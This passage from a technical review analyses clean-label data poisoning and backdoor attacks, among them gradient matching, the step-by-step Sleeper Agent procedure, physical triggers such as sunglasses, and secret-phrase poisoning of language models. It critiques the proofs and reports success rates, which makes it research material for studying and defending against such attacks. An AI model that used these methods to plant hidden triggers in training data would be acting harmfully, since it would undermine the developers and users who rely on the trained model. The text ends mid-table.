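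The results offer a rare comparison between gradient matching and adding the keys directly to the training data. Bouaziz and colleagues trained vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, on ImageNet with a 0.1% poisoning budget spread over ten keys. The assigned label was among a model's ten most likely answers for 87.5% of the keys, compared with 1% by chance, but it was the top answer for only 10%. When they instead added the keys with their labels to the training data, it was the top answer for 85%.

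They also tried ordinary test images as keys, which is close to a standard targeted attack. The assigned label was among the top ten predictions 27.5% of the time but was never the top one. Each key had only about 130 poisons, and the training recipe used heavy augmentation, so this does not contradict the ImageNet results of Geiping and colleagues. It shows that a marker can be useful even when its effect is too weak for an attack to succeed.

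*Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) adapts the scheme to sound recordings. Text is more difficult because it consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker can't change by a small amount. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) let each position in a poison hold a weighted mixture of tokens, adjusted the weights until the poison's gradient lined up with that of a secret phrase, and then drew actual tokens from the mixture. They pretrained language models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on data in which poisons made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The models learned to favour the secret response to a secret prompt, although the phrase appeared nowhere in the data. These poisons weren't altered versions of existing text, so they had no equivalent of the perturbation bound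 that makes image poisons hard to spot. Inserting the secret phrase itself was again more effective, but a developer could find it in the training data and filter it out of the model's answers.

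## Why matching at one set of weights affects a whole training run

Gradient matching aligns the poisons with the adversarial gradient only at the surrogate's weights. A victim model starts from different random weights and, in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Geiping and colleagues, trains for about 15,600 steps. The matching loss doesn't take into account the weights along that path. Geiping and colleagues explain why the attack can still work by adapting a classical result on the convergence of descent methods. They show that if the training gradient keeps pointing partly in the same direction as the adversarial gradient, ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss.

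### Deriving the step-size condition

Let $g$ be the training gradient at the victim's current weights, computed on all the data including the poisons, and let $a$ be the adversarial gradient at the same weights. Assume that the attacker's loss is smooth, meaning that moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes $a$ by at most $Md$ for some constant $M$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ then gives

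$$\mathcal{A}(\theta-\alpha g)\;\le\;\mathcal{A}(\theta)-\alpha\langle a,g\rangle+\tfrac{M}{2}\,\alpha^2\|g\|^2$$

The middle term is the fall in the attacker's loss that the slope predicts, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. If $\gamma$ is the angle between the two gradients, then $\langle a,g\rangle=\|a\|\,\|g\|\cos\gamma$, and the attacker's loss is certain to fall when

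$$\alpha M<2\cos\gamma\,\frac{\|a\|}{\|g\|}$$

The cosine must therefore be positive and the step small enough. The appendix of *Witches' Brew* gives this condition without the factor of 2 because it starts from a looser smoothness bound, so its condition is stricter than necessary but still sufficient.

The main text, however, prints the ratio upside down, with $\|g\|$ above $\|a\|$, while the appendix has it right. A longer training gradient moves the weights further at a given step size, so the step size has to be smaller, but the printed condition would allow a larger one. For example, with a single weight $\theta=1$, an attacker's loss of $\theta^2/2$ (so $a=1$ and $M=1$) and a training gradient of 10, the correct limit on the step size is 0.2. A step size of 0.1 takes the weight to 0, where the attacker's loss is zero. The printed condition can allow a step size of 1, which takes the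 weight to −9 and raises the attacker's loss from 0.5 to 40.5.

The error also makes the condition look very strict when it is actually loose. This happens late in training if the model fits its data but still does not predict the adversarial label, because its training gradient is then small and its adversarial gradient is large.

Geiping and colleagues also evaluated the bound during real training runs. They didn't know the smoothness constant $M$, so they assumed $\alpha M$ was at most 1, reasoning that gradient descent would otherwise fail to converge. But that argument applies to the training loss, whereas $M$ describes the smoothness of the attacker's loss on one image, which may curve much more sharply than an average over 50,000 images. The check is therefore weak evidence that real training steps are small enough.

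### What the proposition does not establish

According to the second half of the proposition, if the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number, the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero. This does not follow, even with the corrected ratio. Suppose the training loss is $(\theta-1)^2/2$, the attacker's loss is $(\theta-2)^2/2$, and training starts at $\theta=0$ with a step size of 0.5. The weight moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on towards 1. Both gradients point the same way at every step, and the steps are always small enough. But training converges to 1, where the attacker's loss is 0.5 and its gradient is −1.

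The proof has a gap because it treats the step size as though it stayed close to its upper limit. In this example, the limit grows without bound as the training gradient vanishes, while the actual step size stays at 0.5. Requiring each step size to be at least a fixed fraction of its limit would repair the argument, but victims don't choose their learning rates that way and usually lower them during training. The appendix also omits a step size in one line and writes a cosine where the algebra gives its square, but neither error affects the claim about single steps.

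Even if the adversarial gradient vanishes, the attack may have failed, because the attacker needs a low loss and the gradient can also be zero at a plateau or a poor local minimum. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a value below about 0.69 guarantees that the model gives the adversarial label more than half the probability. The proposition puts no such limit on the final loss, so it does not fully support Geiping and colleagues' summary that the victim unwittingly optimizes the original bilevel objective locally.

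The proof also assumes that every step uses the whole training set, but the victim models in the experiments were trained on batches of 128 images, with momentum and weight decay. At a 1% budget, about 28% of such batches contain no poison and another 36% contain only one. Since no single poison has to match the adversarial gradient, steps on particular batches can raise the attacker's loss even if the average step lowers it. The average may be a reasonable approximation when the learning rate is low, because the weights change little over a few dozen batches, but it is harder to defend when the rate is high.

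Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that continued alignment is the strongest assumption. They argue that alignment can carry over from the surrogate's weights to others because, with no limit on the pixel changes, the best poison would be a copy of the target image, which matches at any weights. A bound of 16 rules out that copy, so experiments are needed to test whether alignment lasts under a realistic bound.

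### How clean data dilutes the poisons

The cosine in the proposition is computed with the whole training gradient, but the cosine that the attacker optimizes leaves out the clean images. *Witches' Brew* uses the same symbol for both. The difference matters a lot at a 1% budget, because 99% of the training gradient comes from images the attacker has not changed.

Take the earlier example again, with an adversarial gradient of (3, 4) and an average poison gradient of (4, 0). Their dot product is 12, and a 1% budget reduces the poisons' contribution to 0.12. The outcome depends on the average gradient of the clean images:

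| Average clean gradient | Contribution of clean images | Contribution of poisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.03, 0.02) | −0.010 | +0.120 | +0.110 |
| (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.495 | +0.120 | −0.375 |

A positive total means that a small training step lowers the attacker's loss, so the attacker gains in the first case and loses in the second. The matching loss is 0.4 in both cases, so the attacker cannot tell them apart from that number alone.

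The budget at which the contributions cancel is about 0.08% in the first case and 4% in the second. Poisons therefore gain influence as the clean gradients shrink, which happens when the model has learned to classify most of the clean images. The example holds the poison gradient fixed, but in practice it also shrinks as the model fits the poisons, so their influence depends on how quickly it shrinks compared with the clean gradient. This supports Chen and colleagues' argument that the size of the poison gradients matters as well as their direction.

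### Alignment during real training runs

To see whether alignment lasts, Geiping and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data. For each epoch, they measured the average cosine between the adversarial gradient and the gradient of each batch. The average started out positive for both models and stayed positive to the end for the poisoned one. It turned negative for the clean model, so ordinary training was raising the attacker's loss, as Huang and Geiping had also found.

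This is the most direct support for the proposition's main assumption, and it includes the diluting effect of the clean data. But an epoch's average can be positive even if many of its steps have negative cosines. The comparison also can't show how much of the difference comes directly from the poisons' gradients, because after a few epochs the two models have different weights and therefore different adversarial gradients. The cosine's size has a larger role in Geiping and colleagues' inequality than they suggest when they call its sign crucial and its size less important. The cosine determines both how large a step can safely be and how far the attacker's loss falls.

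Souri and colleagues made a similar measurement for their backdoor attack, but compared the adversarial gradient with the gradient of the poisons alone. They followed three ResNet-18 models through training on CIFAR-10. One trained on clean data, with ordinary images from the class of the adversarial label standing in for the poisons. Another trained on poisons from a basic version of the attack, which had an average success rate of 33.95%. The third trained on poisons from the full attack, which retrains the surrogate while computing the poisons and chooses images with large gradients. The full attack had an average success rate of 85.27%, and the gradient of its poisons was much better aligned with the adversarial gradient.

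Souri and colleagues present this as evidence that their additions give better estimates of the victim's adversarial gradients, but the experiment doesn't test that directly. It computes both gradients at the victim's own weights, so it shows that the poisons work better there, but not how closely the surrogate's adversarial gradient resembled the victim's. A direct test would compute the adversarial gradient on both networks at matching stages of training. Even then, a low cosine between their gradients would not necessarily mean that the surrogate was a poor substitute for the victim, because two networks with different random starts may arrange similar features in different channels.

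The average over all the poisons can also hide large differences between them. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tried different combinations of 500 gradient-matching poisons to find the smallest subset that was enough for the attack to succeed. When the victim trained from scratch, that subset was about 8% of the poisons, or roughly 40 images. When the victim trained only a new last layer, about 90% of the poisons were effective.

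Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of weights. The gradient of a whole network has millions of entries, and small pixel changes can rarely make an image reproduce it. They suggest that the exceptions are images near which the loss changes sharply, so that a small change in the pixels changes the gradient a lot. The measurements are consistent with this explanation, but searching through combinations of poisons does not prove it.

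During training, the gradients of the effective poisons became more similar to the target's adversarial gradient but remained very different from one another. Both are possible because many weakly aligned gradients can add up to a strongly aligned one. For example, forty mutually perpendicular gradients of equal length can each have a cosine of only 0.16 with the adversarial gradient while their sum points in exactly the same direction as it. Because the poisons' gradients differ so much from one another, defenders can find and drop effective poisons by looking for examples whose gradients have few close neighbours.

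The result also suggests that good alignment at the surrogate's weights does not guarantee that a particular poison will matter. The attacker computed all 500 poisons together to lower one matching loss, yet most of them were unnecessary. An attack could therefore fail if the victim trains on most of the poisons but leaves out a few dozen that matter.

### When alignment at the start is enough

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) considers users who train a shared model together, one of whom sends false gradients. For convex models, if those gradients and the model both converge, the malicious user can instead supply a fixed dataset that brings the model as close as desired to the same final weights. The dataset only has to reproduce the gradient at the end, because a convex problem leads to the same solution whatever path training takes. Training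 a deep network can end at many different weights, so the gradients along the way matter too.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) tested the corresponding idea on neural networks by constructing data points whose gradients imitated a malicious gradient as closely as possible, with the aim of lowering overall accuracy. Some of these attacks did severe damage, but poisoning was generally less effective than sending the malicious gradients directly. Restricting the attacker to gradients that real data points can produce therefore weakens the attack, even without a tight perturbation bound.

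More recent theory drops the assumption of alignment at every step. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images and are fine-tuned by direct preference optimization, in which each training example pairs a better answer with a worse one. The attacker changes only the pixels of some images, by at most 8, and all the preferences remain correct. In one task, the attacker wants the model to call red traffic lights green. The attacker's loss $\mathcal{A}$ is the model's average preference for the correct answer over the wrong one on a set of target images, so a negative value means that the preference has reversed.

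Let $s_0$ be the dot product of the adversarial gradient and the full training gradient at the starting weights. Suppose the training gradient is never longer than $G$, and that moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the dot product by at most $Rd$. After $k$ steps the weights have moved by at most $\alpha Gk$, so the dot product is still at least $s_0-\alpha RGk$. Inserting this into the inequality for a single step and adding up $K$ steps gives

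$$\mathcal{A}(\theta_K)\;\le\;\mathcal{A}(\theta_0)-\alpha K\Big(s_0-\frac{\alpha}{2}\big[RG(K-1)+MG^2\big]\Big)$$

The term with $K-1$ penalizes drift from the starting weights. It grows with every step, so the guarantee covers only a limited stretch of training. For small step sizes, the guaranteed fall in the attacker's loss peaks at roughly $s_0^2/(2RG)$ after about $s_0/(\alpha RG)$ steps. Beyond that point, the gradients may no longer be aligned. Lowering the learning rate does not raise the peak, because the guarantee then covers more steps but each one moves the weights less. Doubling the initial dot product makes the peak roughly four times as large.

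Jian and Yang also derive the amount of poison needed. Suppose the initial dot product must exceed some threshold $\kappa$ for the guarantee to hold. If $s_c$ and $s_p$ are the average dot products for clean and poisoned examples, and $s_c$ is below $\kappa$, the number of poisons per clean example must exceed

$$\frac{\kappa-s_c}{s_p-\kappa}$$

and $s_p$ must be larger than $\kappa$. With the second clean gradient from the table, $s_c=-0.5$ and $s_p=12$. A threshold of 0 requires about 4.2 poisons per 100 clean examples, which is the 4% break-even budget again. A threshold of 1 requires 13.6. If the poisons' own average does not reach the threshold, adding more of them never secures the guarantee.

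The experiments support this emphasis on the dot product. Poisons equal to 2% of the training pairs made Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with two billion weights, call 98% of red traffic lights green. Choosing the poisons by their dot products instead of at random raised the success rate by six to seven percentage points in each of three tasks. Most of the effect came from the optimized pixel changes, since random changes of the same maximum size had almost no effect.

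The theorem suits fine-tuning a public model better than training from scratch, because the attacker can compute gradients at the victim's exact starting weights and the training run is short. A victim who trains from scratch starts at random weights that the attacker doesn't know, and the drift penalty soon outweighs any initial alignment. Even for fine-tuning, the theorem assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW on small batches. The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition, so an attack that fails to meet it may still succeed.

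### When the budget is too small

Fewer results show when poisoning cannot succeed. Lu and colleagues derived one, the minimum share of poisons needed to make training stop at a chosen set of weights. Least-squares regression has no such minimum because a single example's gradient can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny share of poisons can cancel the clean gradient at any chosen weights if the poisons can take any values. For classifiers, the minimum still applies when poisons are restricted to small pixel changes, because the restriction can only make the chosen weights harder to reach.

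Xu and colleagues applied this threshold to attacks on single images, computing it for the weights that a clean model reaches after the smallest single step that produces the adversarial label. On CIFAR-10, the average thresholds for the easiest and hardest adversarial labels in each class ranged from 0.04% to 0.34% of the data, or about 20 to 170 images. These averages are all well below the usual 1% budget, which is consistent with the high success of gradient matching there. The hardest label had a higher average than the easiest in eight of the ten classes. But the spread between images was larger than the average in every case, so the threshold is a poor predictor for any one image.

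The threshold is also not a true minimum budget for changing one prediction. Many other sets of weights would give the target the adversarial label, and some may need fewer poisons than the set Xu and colleagues chose. The threshold also assumes that training reaches a zero gradient, which real training usually doesn't. An attack below the threshold can therefore succeed without contradicting the theorem.

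Differences between images are larger at smaller budgets, however. In a test on dogs, Xu and colleagues compared the images that clean models found easiest to classify with those they found hardest. With a 1% budget, gradient matching succeeded on about 96% of the easy images and 99% of the hard ones. The rates fell to 59% and 95% at 0.25%, and to 26% and 66% at 0.1%, or 50 poisons. Dilution would explain this pattern if training on clean data opposes the adversarial label more strongly for images the model recognizes easily, but the experiment did not measure the gradients needed to settle this.

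## From one target image to a trigger that works on many images

Gradient matching works well on one target image, but Geiping and colleagues found that it works much less well on several unrelated ones. A backdoor has to change the predictions for a whole class of images, most of which the attacker has never seen. Gradient matching can still produce one because the triggered images all share the trigger, which the attacker can exploit when making the poisons.

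Only the attacker's loss has to change. Let $z_1,\dots,z_K$ be images that the attacker has and wants the model to misclassify. The loss is now an average:

$$\mathcal{A}(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f(z_k;\theta),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The adversarial gradient is the average of the $K$ gradients. With $K=1$, this is the attack on a single target image. To attack a physical object, the attacker uses several photographs of it. For a backdoor, the attacker takes ordinary images of the source class and adds the trigger to each.

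To see the effect of averaging in a simplified model, suppose each image's adversarial gradient has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 5, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. The attacker aligns the poisons' gradient exactly with the average of the adversarial gradients. The table gives the resulting fall in the attacker's loss per unit of distance the weights move.

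| Images averaged | Fall for an image the attacker used | Fall for a new image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

When the attacker optimizes the poison for one image, nearly all of its effect depends on features that no other image shares. Averaging over more images with the same trigger cancels out these image-specific features, so the poison has less effect on each known image but more on new ones. Unrelated targets share almost no features, so averaging over them only weakens the attack. With four such targets, the effect on each would be half as large as with one.

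### Many views of one object

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether poisons computed for one photograph of a car would also work on photographs from other angles. Poisons made with the original gradient-matching attack mostly failed. The attack succeeded more often only when the tested range of angles included the one the attacker had used.

The attack did much better on the other views when it used ten photographs of each car and a matching loss that also accounted for gradient size. On CIFAR-10, average success over four architectures was 63.7% with the cosine loss, 77.0% with the squared distance and 83.2% with their product. Models trained on clean data gave the adversarial label to at most about 1% of the photographs.

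More than half of the 19.5-point gain over the cosine loss comes from one small convolutional network, on which the cosine loss did very badly. On the other three architectures, the gain averages 10.6 points. Including gradient size in some form seems to matter more than the exact formula. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the two losses, after dividing the distance by the length of the adversarial gradient so that their scales were similar. The sum averaged 81.3% and beat the product on the small network.

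They also offer a mathematical argument for why size should help with unseen views. Take two sets of poisons whose gradients point in the same direction, with cosine $c$ to the average adversarial gradient $g_{\text{adv}}$, but let one gradient be longer. For a small enough training step, the longer gradient lowers the attacker's loss more on any new photograph $x$ whose own adversarial gradient $g(x)$ satisfies

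$$\|g(x)-g_{\text{adv}}\|<c\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|$$

The inequality is correct, but it explains less than the researchers suggest. Lengthening the gradient without changing its direction has the same effect as taking a larger step on the poisons, which also helps on the known photographs. The argument is therefore a reason to expect a stronger attack, but not one that carries over better to new views. It also doesn't explain why the squared distance alone did much worse than the cosine loss on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

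Chen and colleagues tried to make up for missing views of an object by flipping and cropping the available photographs, but this made the original attack succeed less often. They suggest that the poisons wasted part of their effect on variations that never occur when a camera moves around the object.

Cars from different angles are a fairly easy case, so the researchers also photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard in two scenes with different backgrounds and lighting. Attacks that used 20 photographs of an object caused victim models trained on the ImageNet subset to misclassify 54.9% of the other photographs of it. The perturbation bound was 8, and the budget was 0.5% of the training set, which equals half the images in an average class because the subset has 100 classes. Two attacks on the full ImageNet dataset, one using a car and one using a household object,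 succeeded on at least 99% of the test photographs, but each was a single trial.

The method also worked on a species of bird, with test images showing different individuals. With 20 photographs of the species, the success rate on ResNet-18 was 71.2%, compared with 59.9% for the cosine loss. Success across different birds is close to what a backdoor requires, but these images share only their natural resemblance, whereas a trigger lets the attacker add a common feature.

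### How Sleeper Agent works

Souri and colleagues released Sleeper Agent in 2021 and published it at NeurIPS in 2022. Their trigger is a coloured patch that covers 8 × 8 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, about 6% of its area. The attacker adds the patch to private copies of source-class images to compute the adversarial gradient. These copies never enter the training set. The poisons are images from the class of the adversarial label, altered only within the perturbation bound.

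For a standard CIFAR-10 attack, the procedure is:

1. Train a surrogate on clean data.
2. Compute the training gradient of each image in the class of the adversarial label, and choose the 500 images with the longest gradients.
3. Place the trigger at random positions on source-class training images, and average their gradients for the adversarial label.
4. Change the pixels of the poisons to bring their training gradient into line with this average, using the cosine loss and signed Adam.
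5. After every 50 steps, retrain the surrogate on the clean images and the current poisons, then continue with both gradients computed at the new weights. Stop after 250 steps, which leaves room for four retrainings.

The last step, surrogate retraining, brings the attack closer to the bilevel problem because the surrogate's weights now depend on the poisons. The attacker still doesn't differentiate through that dependence.

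Souri and colleagues measured the contribution of each addition on ResNet-18, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fixed in the bottom-right corner | 19.25% | 3.01 |
| Random placement | 33.95% | 4.57 |
| Random placement and retraining | 59.42% | 5.78 |
| Random placement and selection | 63.49% | 6.13 |
| All three | 85.27% | 5.90 |

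Retraining alone adds about 25 points to the version with random placement, and selection alone adds about 30. Together they add 51, nearly the sum of the two, so they probably solve largely separate problems.

A trigger works better when it is placed at random positions, even though the poisons must then prepare the model for more situations. A likely reason is that a fixed patch gives an adversarial gradient tied to one corner of the image. Augmentation shifts and flips the poisons during the victim's training, which makes it hard for them to teach a signal that depends on one exact position. Averaging the gradient over positions leaves mainly the patch's appearance, which the model can learn from changes anywhere in an image. Random placement also suits an attacker who cannot control exactly where the trigger appears.

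Images that the surrogate already classifies confidently have short gradients, and the cosine loss does not lengthen them. Sleeper Agent therefore selects images whose gradients are already long, whereas Chen and colleagues changed the loss.

However, selection requires a choice of images. Souri and colleagues assume that attackers post their own pictures online and can decide which ones to alter. An attacker who controls only 500 particular images of a class would have no others to choose from, so the 59% success rate without selection is a better guide to that case.

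Poisons computed on a surrogate trained only on clean data can overfit to that surrogate. As the victim trains on the poisons, both their gradients and the adversarial gradient change. Retraining the surrogate on data that includes the current poisons lets the attacker see how a model responds to them and adjust them to what it has not yet learned. Success rose from 63.5% with no retraining to 70.7% with two rounds and 85.3% with four. Eight rounds gave 86.5%, too small a gain to justify the extra computation. On ImageNet, two rounds raised the success rate from 22% to 44%.

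Using more surrogates can partly replace retraining. Four ResNet-18 surrogates with different random starts reached 74.8% without retraining, compared with 85.3% for one surrogate retrained four times. Four surrogates with four rounds of retraining reached 88.5%. The standard errors are between four and six points, so 85.3% and 88.5% are practically the same.

Retraining doesn't help every attack. Chen and colleagues found that more rounds of retraining made their attack on cars stronger, but on the benchmark for single target images, retraining lowered the success rate from 52% to 38% on ResNet-18 and from 38% to 24% on average over three architectures. They leave the reason open. The retrained surrogate may already give the single target the adversarial label, which would make the adversarial gradient very small and its direction a poor guide for further changes. With a whole class of triggered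 images, some are likely to remain correctly classified and keep the gradient informative.

### Results when the attacker knows the architecture

Souri and colleagues trained victims with the same architecture as the surrogate but from new random weights. With all three additions, a 1% budget and a bound of 16, Sleeper Agent reached an attack success rate of 85% on ResNet-18, 75% on the older convolutional network VGG11, and 73% on MobileNetV2. The ResNet-18 victims classified 91.5% of source-class images correctly without the trigger and 13% with it. Their overall accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% for models trained on clean data.

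Success depends heavily on how much the attacker may change each pixel:

| Perturbation bound | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, ResNet-18 | 37% | 56% | 63% | 78% | 85% |

Halving the bound from 16 to 8 reduces the attack's successes by more than half. Souri and colleagues tested the tighter bounds because earlier research had found that people could effectively detect poisoned images by inspecting them. At a bound of 8, the poisoned images are harder to spot, but a typical victim model assigns the adversarial label to fewer than half of triggered images. The attack still has some effect at budgets below 1%.

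The pattern on the patch makes little difference. Randomly generated patches had an average success rate of 82%. Size matters more, at least on CIFAR-10, where a 6 × 6 pixel patch reached only 65% even though the researchers raised the perturbation bound to 20 to compensate.

Unlike feature collision, this attack does not need its poisons to come from the class of the adversarial label, and neither does MetaPoison's multi-class scheme. When Souri and colleagues chose the images with the largest gradients from all ten classes, the attack was weaker, with a success rate of 42% at a 1% budget and 67% at 3%.

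On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 16, the success rate was 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2. The trigger covered less than 2% of each image. Random guessing would give the adversarial label 0.1% of the time, so the backdoor works, though it fails on most triggered images. On ResNet-18, enlarging the patch to 45 × 45 pixels raised the success rate to 50.5%, and tightening the bound to 8 with the standard patch lowered it to 28%.

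The poisoned models were also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. ResNet-18 scored 67.8% when poisoned and 69.8% when clean, and MobileNetV2 scored 68.6% and 71.9%. A victim might notice a drop of two or three points. However, the clean figures have no error margin and probably describe the public pretrained networks the researchers started from. If so, the difference may come from the training recipe rather than the poisons.

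### Why the averages hide so much

With four rounds of retraining, the attack succeeded on more than 95% of triggered images in most trials, but a minority of much weaker attacks pulled the average down to 85%. The experiment with random patches had 24 runs, each with its own patch and its own randomly drawn pair of classes. Its standard error of 5.8 points implies that success rates had a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs.

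Souri and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the choice of source class and adversarial label. In some classes, the object fills most of the image and can dominate the model's decision even when the patch is present. An attacker who can choose the pair can therefore beat the average, as with single targets, but the published figures do not show which pairs are hard.

### Feature collision with a hidden trigger

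Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) used feature collision to keep the trigger out of the training data before Sleeper Agent did. Their attack alters images from the class of the adversarial label until their features resemble those of source-class images with the trigger. The original attack needed a fixed pretrained feature extractor that the attacker knew, and it worked only on hand-picked pairs of classes.

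Souri and colleagues compared the two attacks on networks trained from scratch, with the same pairs of classes, budget and bound. Feature collision had an average success rate of 4.1% over three architectures, while Sleeper Agent reached 80.5%. Another clean-label backdoor, which adds a visible trigger to the poisons, reached 3.7%. They had to make that trigger fainter to keep it within the bound, which removed much of what the attack relied on.

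### Physical objects as triggers

Souri and colleagues added their patches digitally to the test images. An attacker can't edit the images from a camera at a door, but can wear something that acts as the trigger. Dao and colleagues give the example of an employee who puts on special sunglasses so that a face recognition system identifies him as the CEO. The sunglasses look different in every photograph depending on the angle, lighting and distance, so the attack needs a trigger that works across many views.

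The victims in this study start from pretrained networks and either train only a new last layer or fine-tune all the layers, so the results are not direct evidence about training from scratch. The attacker knows the architecture and can alter some correctly labelled photographs of the CEO.

Dao and colleagues treat the attack as a form of dataset distillation (also called dataset condensation). An attacker who could change labels would add photographs of the employee in sunglasses, labelled as the CEO. The clean-label attacker looks for small changes to photographs of the CEO that have the same effect on training. Dao and colleagues tried three ways of measuring how close the two effects are.

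Parameter matching compares weights. From the surrogate's current weights $\theta_t$, the attacker takes one training step on the poisons to reach $\theta_{t+1}(\delta)$. A copy takes $m$ steps on the mislabelled photographs to reach $\theta^*_{t+m}$. The attacker then minimizes

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{par}}(\delta)=\frac{\|\theta^*_{t+m}-\theta_{t+1}(\delta)\|_2^2}{\|\theta^*_{t+m}-\theta_t\|_2^2}$$

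With $m=1$, plain gradient descent and equal step sizes, this becomes

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{par}}(\delta)=\frac{\|g_{\text{poi}}(\delta)-g_{\text{adv}}\|_2^2}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|_2^2}$$

where both gradients are averages over their images. This is the squared distance that Chen and colleagues used, divided by a constant. With larger $m$, a single step on the poisons has to reproduce several steps on the mislabelled photographs. If the adversarial gradient stayed constant during those steps, the poisons' gradient would have to be $m$ times as long. Small pixel changes to correctly classified images may not be able to achieve that.

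Gradient matching uses the same cosine loss as Sleeper Agent, with several additions. The attacker saves the surrogate's weights at intervals during training on the poisons, and draws from these saved weights while optimizing, so that the poisons fit more than one stage of training. The attacker also replaces cross-entropy in the adversarial gradient with

$$\max(F_s-F_{\text{adv}},\,-k)$$

where $F_s$ and $F_{\text{adv}}$ are the model's scores for the source class and the adversarial label. This loss falls until the adversarial label leads by $k$. Dao and colleagues think it works better because it includes the score of the source class explicitly.

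Feature matching avoids training gradients and compares average features:

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{feat}}(\delta)=\Big\|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi(z_k)-\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\phi(x_i+\delta_i)\Big\|_2^2$$

Here the $z_k$ are photographs with the trigger and the $P$ poisons are the altered photographs. With one of each, this is the first term of the feature-collision objective. With many, only the averages have to agree, so no poison has to resemble any particular photograph with the trigger.

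### Tests with sunglasses, tennis balls and phones

Dao and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven objects and added images of 90 public figures to make a dataset of 100 identities. For a second task, they photographed cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book and added the cats to a dataset of 45 other mammals. In the main tests, the attacker altered about 30 images, which is less than 0.3% of the training set but 10% of the images with the adversarial label. The perturbation bound was 16.

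| Attack success rate | Mislabelled photographs | Parameter matching | Gradient matching | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses, last layer only | 99.3% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Sunglasses, all layers | 99.5% | 65.8% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Tennis ball, last layer only | 89.9% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Tennis ball, all layers | 73.0% | 26.9% | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| Phone, last layer only | 77.9% | 84.7% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
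| Phone, all layers | 56.4% | 2.2% | 61.5% | 32.2% |

The attack was easy on faces, probably because a trigger such as sunglasses always sits in the same place. A fake beard worked at least 99% of the time with all three methods. A tennis ball or phone can appear anywhere near a cat and at any size, and with these triggers the methods differed sharply once the victim fine-tuned all the layers. Gradient matching worked best, and parameter matching almost failed with the phone. Feature matching lost much of its effect, as feature collision does when the feature extractor can change.

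The clean-label attack did slightly better than adding mislabelled photographs to the training set. Dao and colleagues say this is because a model memorizes a few mislabelled photographs, whereas the poisons teach it general features of the trigger. Another, simpler explanation is that the clean-label attacker computed the poisons from half of all the trigger photographs, so 30 poisons could carry information from far more than 30 photographs. The advantage was also only two points for the tennis ball and five for the phone when all layers were fine-tuned, over three runs with a single pair of classes for each trigger.

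The success rates probably overstate how well the attack works on new photographs, because the researchers tested it on all the trigger photographs, including the half that the attacker had used. In the worst case, the attack would have succeeded on every photograph in that half, and its success rate on unseen photographs would be only 23% for the phone (61.5% overall) and about 51% for the tennis ball (75.3% overall), but still 98% for sunglasses. Chen and colleagues kept the photographs the attacker used separate from the unseen ones, which makes their results on unseen views more reliable.

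In a separate comparison with all layers fine-tuned, the improved gradient matching reached 74% with the tennis ball and 66% with the phone, against 63% and 51% for Sleeper Agent. The older feature-collision attack reached about 1% or less. The comparison slightly favours the improved method, which used a penalty on pixel changes instead of a strict bound. But its results were similar in the main tests, which used a strict bound and more retraining.

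Fine-tuning also lets the attacker use smaller changes. With the tennis ball trigger and 10% of the class poisoned, gradient matching succeeded 55% of the time at a bound of 4, compared with 65% at a bound of 16. The share of poisoned images mattered more. At a bound of 16, success rose from 17% with 2.5% of the class poisoned to 93% with 30% poisoned.

When Dao and colleagues amplified the pixel changes, the outlines of sunglasses and beards became visible in the altered faces, and several ball-like shapes appeared in a picture of a koala. The optimization had therefore added traces of the trigger to the poisons, though a casual viewer would not notice them.

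Physical backdoors can also activate by accident. Objects other than the chosen trigger, or images from classes other than the source class, can make a poisoned model give the adversarial label. People wear sunglasses every day, whereas a digital patch with an unusual pattern is unlikely to appear in ordinary pictures. If the model reacted to other glasses or other wearers, the attacker would lose control over when the backdoor activates, and the victim might discover it from mistakes in normal use.

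## Optimized triggers and very small poison budgets

Sleeper Agent needs 500 poisons to reach its 85% success rate on CIFAR-10. Souri and colleagues also tested smaller budgets on a ResNet-18, using the same kind of patch and a perturbation bound of 16.

| Number of poisons | 50 | 100 | 250 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the training set | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Share of the class with the adversarial label | 1% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
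| Attack success rate | 25% | 50% | 72% | 81% | 85% |

The second 50 poisons add as much as the first 50, about 25 percentage points, while the last 250 add only 13. The standard errors are four to six points, so 400 and 500 poisons are practically equivalent. With 25 poisons, the attack reached only 13% in a later test by Souri, Bansal and colleagues. An attacker who controls a few dozen images therefore needs a better trigger or better images to start from.

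### What the percentages leave out

Because the attacker usually takes all the poisons from one class, the same stated budget of 0.05% means very different things on different datasets:

| Training set | Images | Images per class | 0.05% of the set | Share of one class |
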